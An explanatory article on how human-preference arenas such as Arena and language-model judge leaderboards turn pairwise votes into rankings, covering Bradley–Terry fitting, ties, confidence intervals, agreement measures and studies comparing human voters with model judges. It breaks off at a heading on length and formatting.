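# Human preference arenas and language-model judges: their weaknesses and whether fixes transfer

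## How votes and judge verdicts become rankings

Preference leaderboards rank language models by how often an evaluator prefers their answers to those of other models. They are useful because much of what people ask for, such as a letter, an explanation or advice, has no single correct answer to check against. In a human-preference arena, people vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. On a judge leaderboard, a language model chooses instead. Both kinds turn pairwise outcomes into one score per model, often with the same statistics, and both have known sources of error. Researchers usually design a fix for one kind, and it may not work on the other.

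The best-known human-preference arena is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was for a time called LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper in which its founders describe the method, reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on some 50 models by January 2024. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard alone listed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026).

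Arena is now also a business, and some of its customers are the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives model developers and other firms detailed analyses of its users' feedback. By June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, though clients pay by usage rather than by subscription (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in a $150 million round reported in January (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by the venture firms Lightspeed and Khosla (HedgeCo.Net, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

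### One battle on Arena

According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor enters their own prompt and the site shows answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer or, if neither stands out, presses "tie" or "both are bad". A visitor who cannot decide yet can continue the conversation with the same two models. After the vote, the site reveals both names and brings in new models.

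Arena asks users to compare answers rather than mark them out of ten because Chiang and colleagues saw no practical way to get tens of thousands of strangers to mark by the same standard. Users write their own prompts, so they determine the mix of questions. In the early data, 77% of conversations were in English, and the average conversation had 1.3 turns. Prompts averaged 95 tokens (word fragments) and answers averaged 269. To keep models anonymous, Arena filters out conversations that contain the name of a model or its maker.

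The ranking uses only one row of data from each battle, recording model A, model B, and who won. Arena samples some pairs more than others, steering votes towards those whose order is still uncertain. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least one of the two models to be publicly available, so the other may not be.

### One comparison on a judge leaderboard

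Arena-Hard, which members of the Arena team built in 2024, replaces both the visitor and the visitor's prompt. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Arena users. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then scored each prompt by how many of seven qualities it had, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. The researchers dropped low-scoring prompts and topics, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. Every model on the leaderboard answers the same 500 prompts.

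For each of those prompts, the model under test writes an answer, and a judge, for instance GPT-4-Turbo again, compares it with the answer of an anchor model, which is the same for every model tested. In Arena-Hard the anchor was GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own solution to the prompt, then gives a verdict on a five-point scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. A heavy loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. The judge then repeats the comparison with the two answers in the opposite order, because judges can favour an answer for its position. Each model receives 1,000 verdicts in total, which cost about $20.

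Two older benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, had made model judging popular the year before. In MT-Bench, a judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, typically without comparing it to another. AlpacaEval, like Arena-Hard, compares each model with a fixed reference and reports a win rate; its version 2.0 also corrects for length. Li and colleagues report that MT-Bench has 160 prompts and AlpacaEval 800, and that running either costs about $10 per model. They compared all three benchmarks on 20 models that led Arena in April 2024. They first measured the share of model pairs that each benchmark could separate, meaning that the two models' confidence intervals did not overlap. The share was 22.6% for MT-Bench, 83.2% for AlpacaEval and 87.4% for Arena-Hard, compared with 85.8% for Arena itself, which had more than 10,000 votes per model.

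Arena-Hard's 500 prompts can match 10,000 votes largely because of how the prompts were selected. In comparisons between pairs of models, the stronger model's advantage in win rate became easier to see as the prompts' quality scores rose. Nearly any model can answer "hi", but models differ more on the prompts Arena-Hard uses, which are not typical of what people ask.

### From outcomes to scores

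Both Arena and Arena-Hard turn outcomes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. It gives each competitor one number. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

which is the same as making the log-odds of a win equal to a − b. Only differences matter: adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so the analyst has to pin one score to a fixed value.

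The formula uses the models' scores to assign a probability to each vote, and maximum likelihood estimation finds the scores that make all the votes users cast, taken together, most probable. In the unweighted version, each model's predicted number of wins against the opponents it met then equals its actual number of wins.

If there are only two models and A wins 60 of 100 battles, the odds are 60 to 40 and the difference in scores is ln(1.5), or 0.405. Suppose there is a third model, and A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A also beats C in only 60 of 100. No three scores can reproduce these results, because two steps of 1.5-to-1 odds imply odds of 2.25 to 1, a 69% win rate, for A over C. The fitted scores instead predict 56.7% for A over B and for B over C, and 63.3% for A over C. A's predicted wins add up to its actual total of 120, but the prediction for every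 pairing is slightly off. Whether one score per model describes the votes well enough therefore has to be checked against the data.

Fitting scores is simpler on a judge leaderboard with an anchor. If each model is compared only with the anchor, and each verdict is a win or a loss, a model's score is the log-odds of its win rate against the anchor. Arena has no common opponent, so it has to rank models through chains of battles with other models.

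Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two ratings after each game. It moved to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, according to University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). Both systems use the same formula for the chance of winning, but Elo updates scores after every battle, while Bradley–Terry fits the whole batch of votes at once. Elo's scores therefore never settle, whereas a batch fit converges on the true scores if such scores exist, according to Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024). Continual updating suits chess players, who improve and decline, but it mostly adds noise for a model with fixed weights. Bradley–Terry also makes it easy to add terms to the regression, such as the difference in length between two answers, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

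#### The point scale

For display, Arena keeps the convention of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The conversion multiplies each fitted score by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and adds a constant. A model that leads by D points then wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A model with a 2-point lead wins about 50.3% of battles. A 30-point lead raises that to 54.3%, and a 100-point lead to 64.0%. At 400 points, the weaker model still wins one battle in eleven. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these win rates unchanged, so a score of 1500 is no measure of how good a model is unless it is compared with other models' scores.

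#### Ties

The formula allows only a win or a loss, but many votes are neither. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a public set of 128,287 human votes, codes a loss as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1. "Winning 54.3% of battles" therefore means that wins plus half the ties equal 54.3% of all battles.

This treatment of ties pulls scores together. Arena also publishes a version of its table without tied votes. In mid-November 2026, the leader in the overall table had 1526 points on 4,273 votes, 25 points ahead of the model in eighth place. Without ties, the leader had 1550 points on 3,309 votes, and its lead over eighth place grew to 31. The order at the top barely changed, but removing ties discarded roughly a quarter of the leader's votes, all of them evidence that the models were close. The gap in points between two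 models therefore depends on how Arena treats ties as well as on the models' answers.

#### Confidence intervals

A different sample of voters would have produced slightly different scores. The bootstrap estimates how different by treating the existing battles as if they were the whole population. A program draws battles at random from the data, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, and then refits the scores. It repeats this perhaps 100 times, and the range of the middle 95% of a model's refitted scores is its 95% interval. Li and colleagues use this method for Arena-Hard.

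Chiang and colleagues compared a form of the bootstrap with "sandwich" standard errors on Arena's votes. The sandwich formula stays valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model is not exactly right, and they chose it because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind the later leaderboards, also computes its intervals with a formula instead of the bootstrap, which is one reason it runs more than 30 times faster than the old code.

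The width of the intervals can be roughly estimated from the number of battles, n. Near even odds, the standard error of a log-odds is about 2/√n. Multiplying by 1.96 for 95% coverage and by 173.7 to convert to points gives a margin of about 680/√n points either way. This estimate ignores ties and the uncertainty in the opponents' scores, but it is close to the published margins. Small leads therefore take many battles to confirm, and reducing a model's margin to one point would take about 460,000.

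All of this concerns only sampling error. If voters tend to favour long answers, more votes will produce a narrower interval around a score that still rewards length.

### Reading a top ten

These were the leading models on Arena's text leaderboard in late November 2026. The scores are Arena's; the margins and vote counts come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home). The word in brackets is the model's effort setting.

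| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,277 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 |
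| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ± 8 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ± 5 | 22,920 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 |

The table spans 26 points. By the formula, the first model should beat the tenth in about 53.7% of battles, an edge a casual user would struggle to notice. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks three places above Claude Opus 4.7 with a lead of 2 points, which gives it an expected win rate of 50.3% between the two.

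First place is also uncertain. Gemini 4 Carbon's confidence interval runs from 1517 to 1537 and overlaps those of the next three models. Claude Opus 5.5, whose interval ends at 1513, is the first model with no overlap. Arena now prints a "rank spread" next to each rank, which gives the best and worst rank the model could hold given all the models' confidence intervals. On the rounded figures here, Carbon's would run from first to fourth. Spreads widen further down the ranking because the models' scores are closer together. In mid-November Arena placed one model eighth, at 1501 ± 4, with a spread from third to fourteenth.

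Checking whether intervals overlap is a cautious way to tell whether two models differ. The intervals for Gemini 4 Argon (1520 ± 5) and Muse Wonder (1512 ± 6) overlap. But if their errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is √(5² + 6²), or about 7.8 points, just under the 8-point difference, which is borderline evidence that Argon is ahead.

Scores can't be compared between boards either. IT之家 lists the same Gemini 4 Carbon at 1769 for web development, where it came fourth. That score is 242 points higher than its other one, but the difference doesn't measure ability because the web development board has its own votes and scale.

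### Comparing two evaluators

Researchers check a judge against human voters with measures at two levels, which are easy to confuse. Agreement is a battle-level measure, the share of battles on which two evaluators choose the same answer. It can be high even if the evaluators can't tell a good answer from a bad one. For example, if model A is much better than its opponent, two evaluators who nearly always pick A will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each evaluator picks each model, from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

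Here are two invented sets of 100 battles between models A and B, with a person and a judge deciding each one.

| | Both pick A | Both pick B | They differ | Agreement | By chance | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B evenly matched | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| A far stronger | 78 | 2 | 20 | 80% | 79% | 0.05 |

(The 20 disagreements split evenly in both rows.) An agreement of 80% is respectable in the first row and nearly worthless in the second.

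Rank correlation measures how similarly two leaderboards order the same models. Spearman's rho depends on how far each model moves between the two orders. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that both leaderboards order the same way, minus the share they order differently. If two leaderboards of five models differ only by a swap of two adjacent models, rho is 0.9 and tau is 0.8.

Against Arena's English-language ranking, Li and colleagues report a rho of 0.93 for Arena-Hard, 0.92 for AlpacaEval and 0.90 for MT-Bench, which makes the three look much alike. Tau separates them more: 0.80, 0.78 and 0.64. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a tau of 0.80 means that about 19 pairs stand in the opposite order, and 0.64 means about 34. (The paper's abstract advertises a correlation of 98.6% for Arena-Hard. The figures here are the ones that set the three benchmarks side by side.)

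A high rank correlation does not require high agreement. Suppose model A is 30 points better than model B, and a voter and a judge each independently pick A 54.3% of the time. They will agree on 50.4% of battles, with a kappa of zero, but given enough battles, both will rank A above B. Averaging many unreliable verdicts can give the right order, so a judge leaderboard may reproduce Arena's ranking even if the judge poorly predicts what a given person would prefer in a given battle.

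### What it means for a fix to transfer

A fix transfers if the same procedure, refitted on the other method's data, removes the same kind of error. For example, if voters favour longer answers, an analyst can add the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry regression and estimate how much each extra hundred words is worth in votes. This fix transfers to a judge leaderboard if adding the same term there, and estimating it from the judge's verdicts, produces scores that no longer reward length. The two estimates may well differ. Applying the voters' estimate to the judge requires the much stronger assumption that the judge and the voters like length equally.

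A researcher can put the same question to a judge again with one thing changed, but usually cannot do this with a voter, and that difference affects nearly every fix. Arena-Hard routinely does this by swapping the order of the two answers. If the verdict changes, the cause is the order or the judge's own randomness, because the prompt and both answers stayed the same. A voter normally votes once, and could not come to the same two answers fresh a minute later. The next visitor brings a new prompt, and the Stanford AIMS Lab notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. To find out whether people favour the answer on the left, an analyst has to average over thousands of battles that also differ in prompt, models and voter, and rely on random placement to even out those differences.

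## What a human vote and a judge's verdict measure

People cite preference leaderboards as evidence of which model users like, which gives correct answers, and which serves users best later, after they have sent the letter it drafted or acted on its advice. A model that does well on one of these usually does well on the others, because people tend to like correct answers and correct answers tend to help. But users may also like a confident, well-organised answer that is wrong, or want reassurance when they need a warning.

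A vote directly records only what one user liked at one moment. A judge's verdict is harder to describe because the judge follows written instructions that often mix several aims. For example, in *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) told their judges to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail in a single verdict.

Neither kind of leaderboard records whether users later change their minds about an answer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people assessed a model's output when they received it and reflected on it again later, and the two assessments often differed. Votes can also fail to reflect what users do next. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the length of the wait for an answer had no detectable effect on votes, but long waits made people less likely to keep asking questions.

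Participants in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) ranked six replies to a person seeking advice, once by what the person would most want to hear and once by what would help most in the long run. The long-run ranking is still a forecast, as a judge's answer to the same question would be. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for users' well-being, argues that training on quick preferences produces assistants that please people when they should sometimes disagree with them. Arena's votes are also quick preferences, so they can't settle whether that is right, but they do provide some evidence about liking and correctness.

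### The argument for replacing voters

The usual case for judge leaderboards has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Votes are the standard. The better model is the one people prefer.
2. Judges agree with votes.
3. Judges can therefore replace voters, at a fraction of the cost.

Researchers often take the first premise as a working assumption. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), for example, treats Arena votes as ground truth when measuring a judge's errors. The usual evidence for the second premise comes from the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 agreed with people about 80% of the time. The figure's meaning has changed as people have repeated it. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (2026) cites it as a correlation of about 80% with human preference rankings, which is a different measure.

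A judge can agree with voters often and still rank models differently, because the ranking depends on whether the disagreements favour particular models, which the agreement rate doesn't measure. Suppose voters give a model 50 wins in 100 battles, and a judge disagrees with them on 20. If the disagreements cancel out, the judge also gives the model 50 wins. If all 20 favour the model, it gets 70 wins and its rating rises by 147 points. Agreement is 80% in both cases.

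### Votes as a standard of correctness

Wu and Aji tested the first premise early on by planting errors. They had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions in 12 versions, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English, and edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. One flawed answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day. Comparing every pair of versions in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. The evaluators were 377 paid crowd workers, GPT-4, Claude-1 and 20 people with at least a master's degree, who covered a sample of 200. These are some of the resulting Elo ratings:

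| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

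The crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, but the experts and both judges did not. Both judges did, however, prefer a long answer with several minor errors to a short correct one, and GPT-4 lowered its ratings more for bad grammar than for major falsehoods. The crowd workers were paid to read answers to other people's questions, while Arena's users ask their own and may care more about the answers.

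To fix this, Wu and Aji asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately and computed a rating for each. On accuracy, GPT-4 now rated the short correct answers at 1158 and the long ones with minor errors at 993, reversing its earlier order. The crowd still rated short correct answers (963) barely above short answers with major errors (955). Separate questions probably did little for the crowd because people were not checking facts, and being asked about accuracy separately did not make them check.

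There is better evidence about Arena itself. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. They used GPT-5.2 to find 2,773 mathematical prompts with a definite answer, then had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash grade both replies, keeping the 2,143 battles on which the two graders agreed. In 23% of these, one reply was right and the other wrong, and voters picked the right one 74% of the time. (The other 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong reply.)

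That is well above chance, so votes do carry information about correctness, and a more accurate model should benefit over thousands of battles. But these questions had definite answers, and requiring two models to agree on the grading probably removed some of the hardest questions, on which voters may do worse.

Both replies were right in 67% of the graded battles, so correctness could not decide the vote. Voters still named a winner in 56% of those battles, and they may have had good reasons, such as a clearer explanation. They also named a winner in 79% of the more than 1,000 battles where the prompt was only a greeting such as "hi there", and good reasons are harder to find for those choices.

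### How far judges agree with voters

The 80% figure leaves out ties and cases where the evaluator was inconsistent. Wu and Aji point out that including both lowers agreement between judges and people in the same 2023 data to about 60%. In their own study, which kept both, Cohen's kappa was only 0.11 between GPT-4 and the crowd, but it was 0.08 between the crowd and the human experts, so the low score alone doesn't show that GPT-4 is a poor judge.

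Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, carried out a much larger check, with 21 judges from nine companies and about 541,000 judgments. They used three sets of answers. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with experts' preferences, and JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs with labels for which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench had 2,981 pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer. Here are five of the judges on the first two sets:

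| Judge | MT-Bench: agreement | MT-Bench: kappa | JudgeBench: agreement | JudgeBench: kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.31 |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which kappa removes, but chance can't be the whole explanation. If the labels A, B and tie are equally common, guessing gives about 33% agreement. Raw agreement of 85% would then mean a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.78, but the audit found about 0.48.

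Ties probably account for the rest. The audit's raw figure omits battles that the human called a tie, while its kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.48 with 33% chance agreement implies that judge and human agree on about 65% of all battles, close to the 60% from 2023. On RewardBench, which has no ties, chance explains nearly all of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement there implies a kappa of 0.91, and the audit reports 0.90. A reported "85% agreement" can therefore mislead, because it counts agreement by chance and leaves out the battles that people found too close to call.

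(The problem also affects comparisons between judges. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), judges agreed with one another 78% of the time, for a kappa of only 0.39.)

A good judge on one benchmark may be a poor one on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro made the top three on all three benchmarks. Some of these changes mean little, because the MT-Bench kappas all lie between 0.38 and 0.51 and a tiny difference can move a judge several places. But the JudgeBench kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama's low rank there reflects a real failure to recognise correct answers.

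The two rankings may differ because OpenAI's models have become far better at finding the correct answer but hardly any better at predicting what people prefer. Between GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026), kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could, so the JudgeBench scores may be too low.

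#### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Disagreement among people may be one reason for the standstill on MT-Bench, since no judge can agree with all of them. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time. A judge matched the majority's choice 72% of the time.

Those two numbers are not directly comparable, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular argument with the same probability p. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.56 when p = 0.67. Under this assumption, one person would match the popular choice 67% of the time, not far below the judge's 72%. A perfect judge, one that always picked the more popular argument, would also agree with any single voter only 67% of the time.

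A fairer test in the same study removed one person at a time and compared how often that person and the judge agreed with the remaining people. The judge agreed at least as often in 84% of these comparisons, so it was about as good as a typical participant at predicting the majority's preferences among persuasive arguments. This is the best case for using judges in place of people, and an agreement rate alone would not have shown it.

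### DSArena: voters and judges on the same reports

The most detailed recent comparison of voters and judges comes from data science, where answers are long reports that take work to check. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an arena where users upload their own data and describe the analysis they want. The user picks one model and the site picks another. Each model works as an agent, running code for 12 minutes on average, and produces a report that averages 13 pages. The user sees both reports in random positions, without the models' names, and votes for one, with no option for a tie.

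Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first with 324 wins in 366 battles, 133 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Users could give reasons for their votes and did so in 1,751 battles. They said the winner was more complete in 61% of those battles, more accurate in 48%, and had better charts in 32%. A regression on all the votes gave similar results after controlling for the competing models and nine features of the reports and runs. Reports with more figures, more tables and longer running times were more likely to win, while extra pages and words had no clear effect.

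Sun and colleagues then gave 500 of the battles to three judges.

| Evaluator | Agreement with voters | Rank correlation with voters | Chose the "more correct" report in 37 conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 | 67.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 | 78.4% |
| Voters | – | – | 40.5% |

With two options in random positions, chance agreement is about 50%, so 67% agreement means a kappa of roughly 0.33. Whether that is poor depends on how often two users would agree about the same reports, and no one knows this because each battle has only one vote. If DSArena's users disagreed as often as the people who compared persuasive arguments, no judge could do better than 67%.

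The judges' rankings support replacing voters less than their agreement rates do. The three judges agree with voters almost equally often, but their rank correlations range from 0.455 to 0.643, well below the 0.93 that Li and colleagues reported for Arena-Hard. Noise explains some of this. The 500 battles give each model about 83 appearances, so each rating has a margin of error of roughly 75 points either way, and the models in fifth to tenth place on the full leaderboard are all within 82 points of each other. Still, replacing these voters with any one of these judges would have produced a noticeably different table.

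#### Figures, pages and tool calls

The disagreements followed a pattern. Voters chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges, and the report with more pages 68.9% of the time, compared with 57.6%. Judges favoured work with many tool calls, meaning steps in which the agent ran code or used other software, more than voters did (67.9% compared with 60.6%). They also more strongly favoured work with many generated files (71.7% compared with 64.9%). Voters and judges barely differed over word count or tables, so a human preference for longer reports does not by itself explain the pattern.

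The 500 battles, however, differ from the full set of 2,038 votes more than a random sample should. Across the full set, the report with more pages won only 50.4% of the time and the one with more figures won 57.2%. The 57.2% for figures is almost exactly the judges' average in the sample. The gaps between voters and judges exist in these 500 battles, but they may be much smaller in the rest, which the judges did not evaluate.

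#### The 37 conflicts

In 37 battles, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Voters chose the more correct report in 15 of them (40.5%), while the judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time. These results alone don't establish that attractive charts sway people or that the judges' verdicts depend on correctness.

But the judges' own assessments determined which report counted as more correct. Their 68% to 78% therefore partly measures whether a judge's verdict matches its own assessment of correctness, and it is a little surprising that the figure isn't higher. The voters may have put charts before correctness, missed the errors, or known their own data and thought the judges were wrong. The sample is also tiny, with a 95% interval for the voters of about 26% to 57%, so they might have been choosing between correctness and charts at random.

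The one example that Sun and colleagues describe favours the judges. In a survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event, the user preferred the report with the stronger charts. Two of the judges gave sound statistical reasons for favouring the other report, because it correctly handled cases whose outcome was still unknown and did not mistake a non-significant result for proof that two groups were the same. An independent statistician could show whether this example is typical by marking all 37 pairs without seeing the votes or verdicts.

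### Whose preference a vote records

So far, "human preference" has meant the average preference of whoever chose to vote. On Arena, those voters were disproportionately people who build software. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts were on developer and AI topics. Some prompts may have no better standard than taste or values, and for those it matters a great deal who votes. In 81 decided battles over political or historical disputes, a reply that took a side beat one that presented several views 54% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

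#### Individual users against the aggregate

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of the 115 people with at least 25 votes in a public Arena dataset, using that person's own votes. They then compared these rankings with Arena's overall ranking. With Bradley–Terry scores, the average rank correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. They conclude that a single leaderboard is actively misleading for most people.

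The data can't support a conclusion that strong. The average user made 59 queries across 20 models, or about six battles per model. By the rough formula 680/√n, each model's margin is nearly 280 points either way. Even a user whose taste matched the average exactly would produce a badly scrambled ranking. A model can also easily win or lose all six battles, and then it has no finite maximum-likelihood score.

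The study's results also depend on the rating method, which is another reason for caution. Switching from Bradley–Terry to Elo raised the average correlation from 0.04 to 0.43. The users and votes were the same, so the difference must come from how the two methods handle scarce data.

Personal tastes surely exist. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' individual scores from the topics and style of their prompts, with 35% less error than a common average for Elo and 12% less for Bradley–Terry. However, they tested the predictor on only 18 users and used the same 18 to choose its design, which tends to make it look more accurate than it is. A simple test would be to split each user's votes in half and check whether one half predicts the other better than the overall ranking does. That would separate taste from noise, though it would need users with far more than 59 votes.

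#### Rising standards for unchanged models

Voters also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Any change over time in the votes on the same pair must come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Over the whole period, such votes made up 17.1% of the total. Fourteen pairs were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The rise remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of prompts, when they looked only at easy English questions, and when they compared votes within periods between changes to the site. The share also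 rose among returning voters, by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

Their explanation is that people judge an answer against a threshold, which rises as AI improves. Bradley–Terry scores imply that an average model on Arena in August 2024 would beat an average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet users rejected both answers in 20.6% of all battles in August 2024, compared with 19.4% in May 2023. The votes don't show whether users wanted more or simply noticed more flaws. The log also contains no text, so prompts may have become harder in ways the controls missed.

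The voters' choice between the two answers was much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points a month. This is reassuring for the order of a leaderboard, but the gaps in rating points can still change. Suppose 64% of votes name a winner and the stronger model gets two thirds of them. If all other votes count as ties, as in Chen and colleagues' ratings, its lead is 75 points. If rising standards cut the share of votes that name a winner to 50%, with the same two-thirds split, the lead shrinks to 58 points, even though neither the models nor anyone's view of which is better has changed.

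Chen and colleagues also tested a correction. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it, and subtracted that change from the model's results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The same approach should work when the operator of a judge leaderboard replaces the judge. The new judge can mark stored answers that the old one has already marked, and the difference between their marks gives the correction. This would be easier than in an arena, because the prompts and answers stay exactly the same.

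#### The taste of one judge

A judge leaderboard avoids most of this variation by having only one evaluator. If the operator keeps the same version of the model, its standards don't rise and no new evaluators join, so results from different months are easier to compare. The drawback is that every verdict reflects the same preferences, and adding prompts only measures those preferences more precisely. A judge chosen in 2024 may also still apply a standard that users no longer hold.

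Replacing the judge can change the result, according to the preregistered study *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026). Pooling several judges may not fix this, because judges tend to resemble each other. In Wu and Aji's study, agreement (kappa) between GPT-4 and Claude-1 was 0.51, far higher than between any other two kinds of evaluator. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, found that extra judges do not necessarily provide independent measurements of the same preference.

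### Validating judges against Arena

Developers usually promote a judge leaderboard by showing that its ranking correlates with Arena's. This argument is circular if the leaderboard is meant to do more than approximate Arena at lower cost. If one judge shares voters' bias toward long answers and another ignores length and checks facts, the first will correlate better with Arena and look like the better judge. A developer who tries many judges and prompts and keeps the combination with the highest correlation selects for voters' mistakes as well as their good judgment. If Arena later adjusts its scores for length and formatting, a different judge may correlate best even though the judges haven't changed.

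A low correlation is just as ambiguous. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), rankings based on a single anchor model had an average Kendall's tau of 0.90 with the ranking the judge produced by comparing every pair of models. The average was 0.48 with Arena's ranking, which means that about a quarter of model pairs were in the opposite order. Using an anchor evidently did little harm on average, but we can't tell from the correlation with Arena's ranking whether the remaining gap comes from the judge's errors, the voters' errors or differences in the prompts.

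*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) aims to do without a human standard and estimates each judge's reliability from the verdicts alone, but it still tests the resulting rankings by their agreement with human-preference benchmarks. Jung and colleagues did the reverse and checked human votes against correctness labels from language models, as did Sun and colleagues in the 37 conflicts.

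If a leaderboard claims only to predict what Arena's users like, votes are the right standard by definition, so checking a judge against them is not circular. The judge is then a forecasting tool and should be tested against new votes on new prompts. Checking correctness requires evidence from outside both methods, such as problems with known answers, errors planted by researchers, or assessments by experts who haven't seen the votes. Checking whether an answer helped the user later requires going back to ask the user or finding out what happened.

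## Length, formatting and tone, and how to adjust for them

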